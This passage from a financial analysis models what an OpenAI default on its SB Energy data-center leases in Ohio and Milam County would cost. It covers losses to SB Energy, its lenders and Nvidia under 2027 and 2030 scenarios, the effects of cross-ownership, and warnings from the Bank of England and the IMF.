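|---|---|---|
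| Expected for 2026 | $35 billion | 61% |
| Annualized, November 2026 | $50 billion | 43% |
| Forecast for 2027 | $105 billion | 20% |
| Forecast for 2030 | $350 billion | 6% |

OpenAI couldn't afford the full rent today, but it won't owe that much until about 2033. In 2030 it would owe about $8.4 billion, or 2.4% of its forecast revenue. Rent due through the end of 2030 would total roughly $13 billion, less than 2% of either estimate of its computing costs.

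The rent OpenAI owes SB Energy is therefore unlikely to cause a default by itself. A more likely cause is a revenue shortfall that leaves OpenAI unable to pay all its suppliers. If its 2030 revenue were 20% below forecast, for example, it would have $70 billion less than planned, more than eight times that year's rent. SB Energy would then be one of many companies demanding payment.

### A default at the end of 2027

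If OpenAI became insolvent at the end of 2027, the Milam County site would be close to opening and the first Ohio buildings would be about a year from completion. Assuming SB Energy spread its planned spending evenly from 2027 to 2032, it would have spent about $28 billion on OpenAI's buildings by then, slightly more than half of it in Milam County.

Nvidia would owe nothing, because none of the Ohio leases would have started. SB Energy would have to sell the unfinished sites or find other tenants for them. As an example, assume that it pays 20% of the cost of each building and borrows the rest, and that it can recover only 40% of what it has spent. The loss would be about $17 billion:

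1. SB Energy would lose the $6 billion of its own money that it had put into the buildings.
2. Lenders would lose $11 billion, or half of what they had lent.

Lenders to a special purpose vehicle could claim only that vehicle's building, not SB Energy's solar farms, unless SB Energy had guaranteed the loans. The owners of the $999 million of notes on the Austin building would not lose directly, because SoftBank's affiliate pays the rent there.

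SB Energy could limit the damage by stopping construction, since about $144 billion of its budget would still be unspent. But its shareholders would lose most of the future profit they had expected from the OpenAI leases. The ordinary shareholders, including SoftBank and OpenAI, would take losses before Ares, because Ares owns preferred shares.

OpenAI could lose the $500 million it invested in SB Energy. It can't use any of its warrants until SB Energy lists, so they would also be worthless in practice if OpenAI became unable to pay its rent before then. After a listing, OpenAI could sell some shares before it ran into trouble, but their price would probably fall as soon as investors doubted its ability to pay.

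The developers of the power supply could lose money too, because they have to start work before the data centers open. An OpenAI default would leave the $33 billion gas plant without the customer it was built for. But the regional grid is already short of capacity, so the plant's owner might be able to sell its electricity there instead.

### A default at the end of 2030

By the end of 2030, all nine guaranteed Ohio buildings and the Milam County site should be open. SB Energy would still be constructing the other eight Ohio buildings. On the same spending schedule, it would have spent about $114 billion on OpenAI's sites.

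The next table again assumes that SB Energy recovers 40% of what it has spent. It also assumes that Nvidia guarantees the full construction cost of the nine buildings and that nobody guarantees the other eight.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on OpenAI's buildings | $28 billion | $114 billion |
| SB Energy loses | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Lenders lose | $11 billion | $12 billion |
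| Nvidia pays | nothing | $50 billion |
| Total loss | $17 billion | $68 billion |

The total loss would be four times as large as in 2027, but Nvidia would bear nearly all of the increase, so SB Energy and its lenders would lose about the same amount. The $18 billion in losses that Nvidia didn't cover would come from Milam County and the unfinished Ohio buildings.

These results depend heavily on the minimum values in Nvidia's contracts. If those values covered only the loans, SB Energy would lose the first $17 billion on the nine buildings, and Nvidia would pay $33 billion. If SB Energy recovered nothing, the loss on the nine buildings and their share of the power supply could slightly exceed Nvidia's limit, and lenders could lose the difference.

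SB Energy could recover only a small part of the lost rent from OpenAI. US bankruptcy law generally limits a landlord's claim for future rent to between one and three years of rent. Even if every building were open, SB Energy could claim at most about $64 billion of OpenAI's $427 billion in future rent, and it might collect only part of that claim. The rest of the rent would be lost unless new tenants replaced OpenAI.

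OpenAI's stake in SB Energy does little to discourage a default. The shares and warrants were worth about $6 billion in June 2026, less than four months of the full rent.

### Why the losses would arrive together

SoftBank and Nvidia, which both finance SB Energy, also own shares in its main tenant.

| | Investment in OpenAI | Investment in SB Energy | Other possible losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | $64.6 billion | $1.5 billion in 2026 | a demand for cash on its loan linked to OpenAI shares |
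| Nvidia | up to $30 billion | up to $3 billion | up to $105 billion under the guarantee, and future chip sales |
| OpenAI | – | $500 million, plus warrants | use of the buildings |
| Ares | none reported | $800 million of preferred shares | none reported |

SoftBank would lose mainly on its stake in OpenAI, where its potential loss would be 43 times the amount it had invested in SB Energy that year. If the new funding round led SoftBank to value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, that stake would be worth about $160 billion on paper. A default would then cause a much larger reported loss, though SoftBank would have spent no more cash.

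Nvidia's losses are linked too, because its revenue depends partly on the tenant it is guaranteeing, as Universal Asset Owners points out. It pays only if OpenAI defaults and SB Energy then can't rent or sell the buildings for enough, so Augment's *Nvidia Guaranteed Up to $105B on OpenAI's Ohio Lease* distinguishes its expected cost from the cap. But a payment is only slightly less likely than a default if weak demand for AI causes both problems. For example, suppose each has a one-in-five chance of happening:

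- If the two are unrelated, there is a 4% chance that Nvidia has to pay.
- If an OpenAI default raises the chance of failing to find a tenant to four in five, there is a 16% chance.

Cross-ownership also means the companies most likely to rescue OpenAI would already be losing money. SoftBank might want to invest more, but its lenders could be demanding cash at the same time. If OpenAI had several unrelated investors and landlords, a problem at one would be less likely to weaken the others.

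### What would soften the losses?

SoftBank and Nvidia might pay to prevent a default because a default could cost them more. In the 2030 example, Nvidia would pay $50 billion after a default, while OpenAI's rent that year would be only $8.4 billion. Lending OpenAI the rent would save Nvidia money if OpenAI recovered. If it didn't, Nvidia would lose the loan as well as the $50 billion. Lucent faced the same choice when it refused Winstar a final $90 million.

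Bankruptcy would not necessarily leave the buildings empty either. OpenAI would still have customers, and a company in US bankruptcy can generally keep the leases it needs and reject the others. Because OpenAI has 17 separate leases in Ohio, it could keep the most useful buildings and give up the rest.

SB Energy could also rent buildings to another AI company, most obviously Anthropic. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion from its listing and a private share sale in November 2026, and its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Rent for the nine guaranteed buildings, about $10 billion a year, would take 15% of that annual revenue. But Anthropic would probably bargain for lower rent if it knew that SB Energy had no other large tenant to turn to.

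The buildings should hold their value better than the chips inside them. Burke argues that lenders can value land, buildings and grid connections over 30 years, and that the Ohio site could outlive five or more generations of chips. That longer life helps the landlord if the next tenant brings its own equipment, but it doesn't create demand for the space.

The State of AI notes that SB Energy would have to find this tenant just after the most prominent AI developer had failed to pay its rent. Demand was already showing signs of weakening in December 2026, when a headline in The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. When AI companies can rent existing capacity for less, they would also pay less rent for a new building.

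### Warnings from central banks and the IMF

In its December 2025 Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion over five years. It expected about half of the money to come from outside the companies, mostly as debt. The Bank warned that growing links between AI firms and credit markets, and among the firms themselves, could increase the risk to financial stability if share prices fell.

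In October 2025, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, told Reuters that the AI boom could end in a bust but was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis, because companies had financed little of it with debt. In January 2026, the IMF listed a fall in AI shares among the main risks to global growth.

The Ohio campus fits the Bank's warning better than Gourinchas's reassurance, because SB Energy will have to borrow most of the cost of building it. Still, the financial system could manage the $11 billion to $12 billion that lenders lose in the two examples if many institutions shared the loss. The greater danger is that the same fall in demand could make many data centers default at once, while a drop in AI shares hurts investors who lent nothing to SB Energy.

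### Does strong demand make a default unlikely?

Nvidia argues that a shortage of computing power, not of customers, limits the leading AI companies. On this view, each new building would let OpenAI serve more customers and earn the money to pay for the building. Estrada (2026) called Nvidia's results for the quarter to July the toughest rebuttal yet to those who see a bubble. Revenue rose 106% from a year earlier to $96.2 billion.

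Nvidia's sales are only indirect evidence that OpenAI can pay its rent, because AI companies also buy chips with investors' money. OpenAI's own results are more relevant. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times what it was a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109% in one quarter. If that improvement continued, OpenAI could easily cover its rent. But Bloomberg attributed the growth partly to aggressive price cuts, and sales were flat between September and November.

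Anthropic is better evidence that an AI company can support itself. Its operating loss for the quarter was only $567 million, on much higher revenue than OpenAI's, although the two companies count some sales differently. Customers are willing to pay large sums for AI, but they can buy it from OpenAI's competitors.
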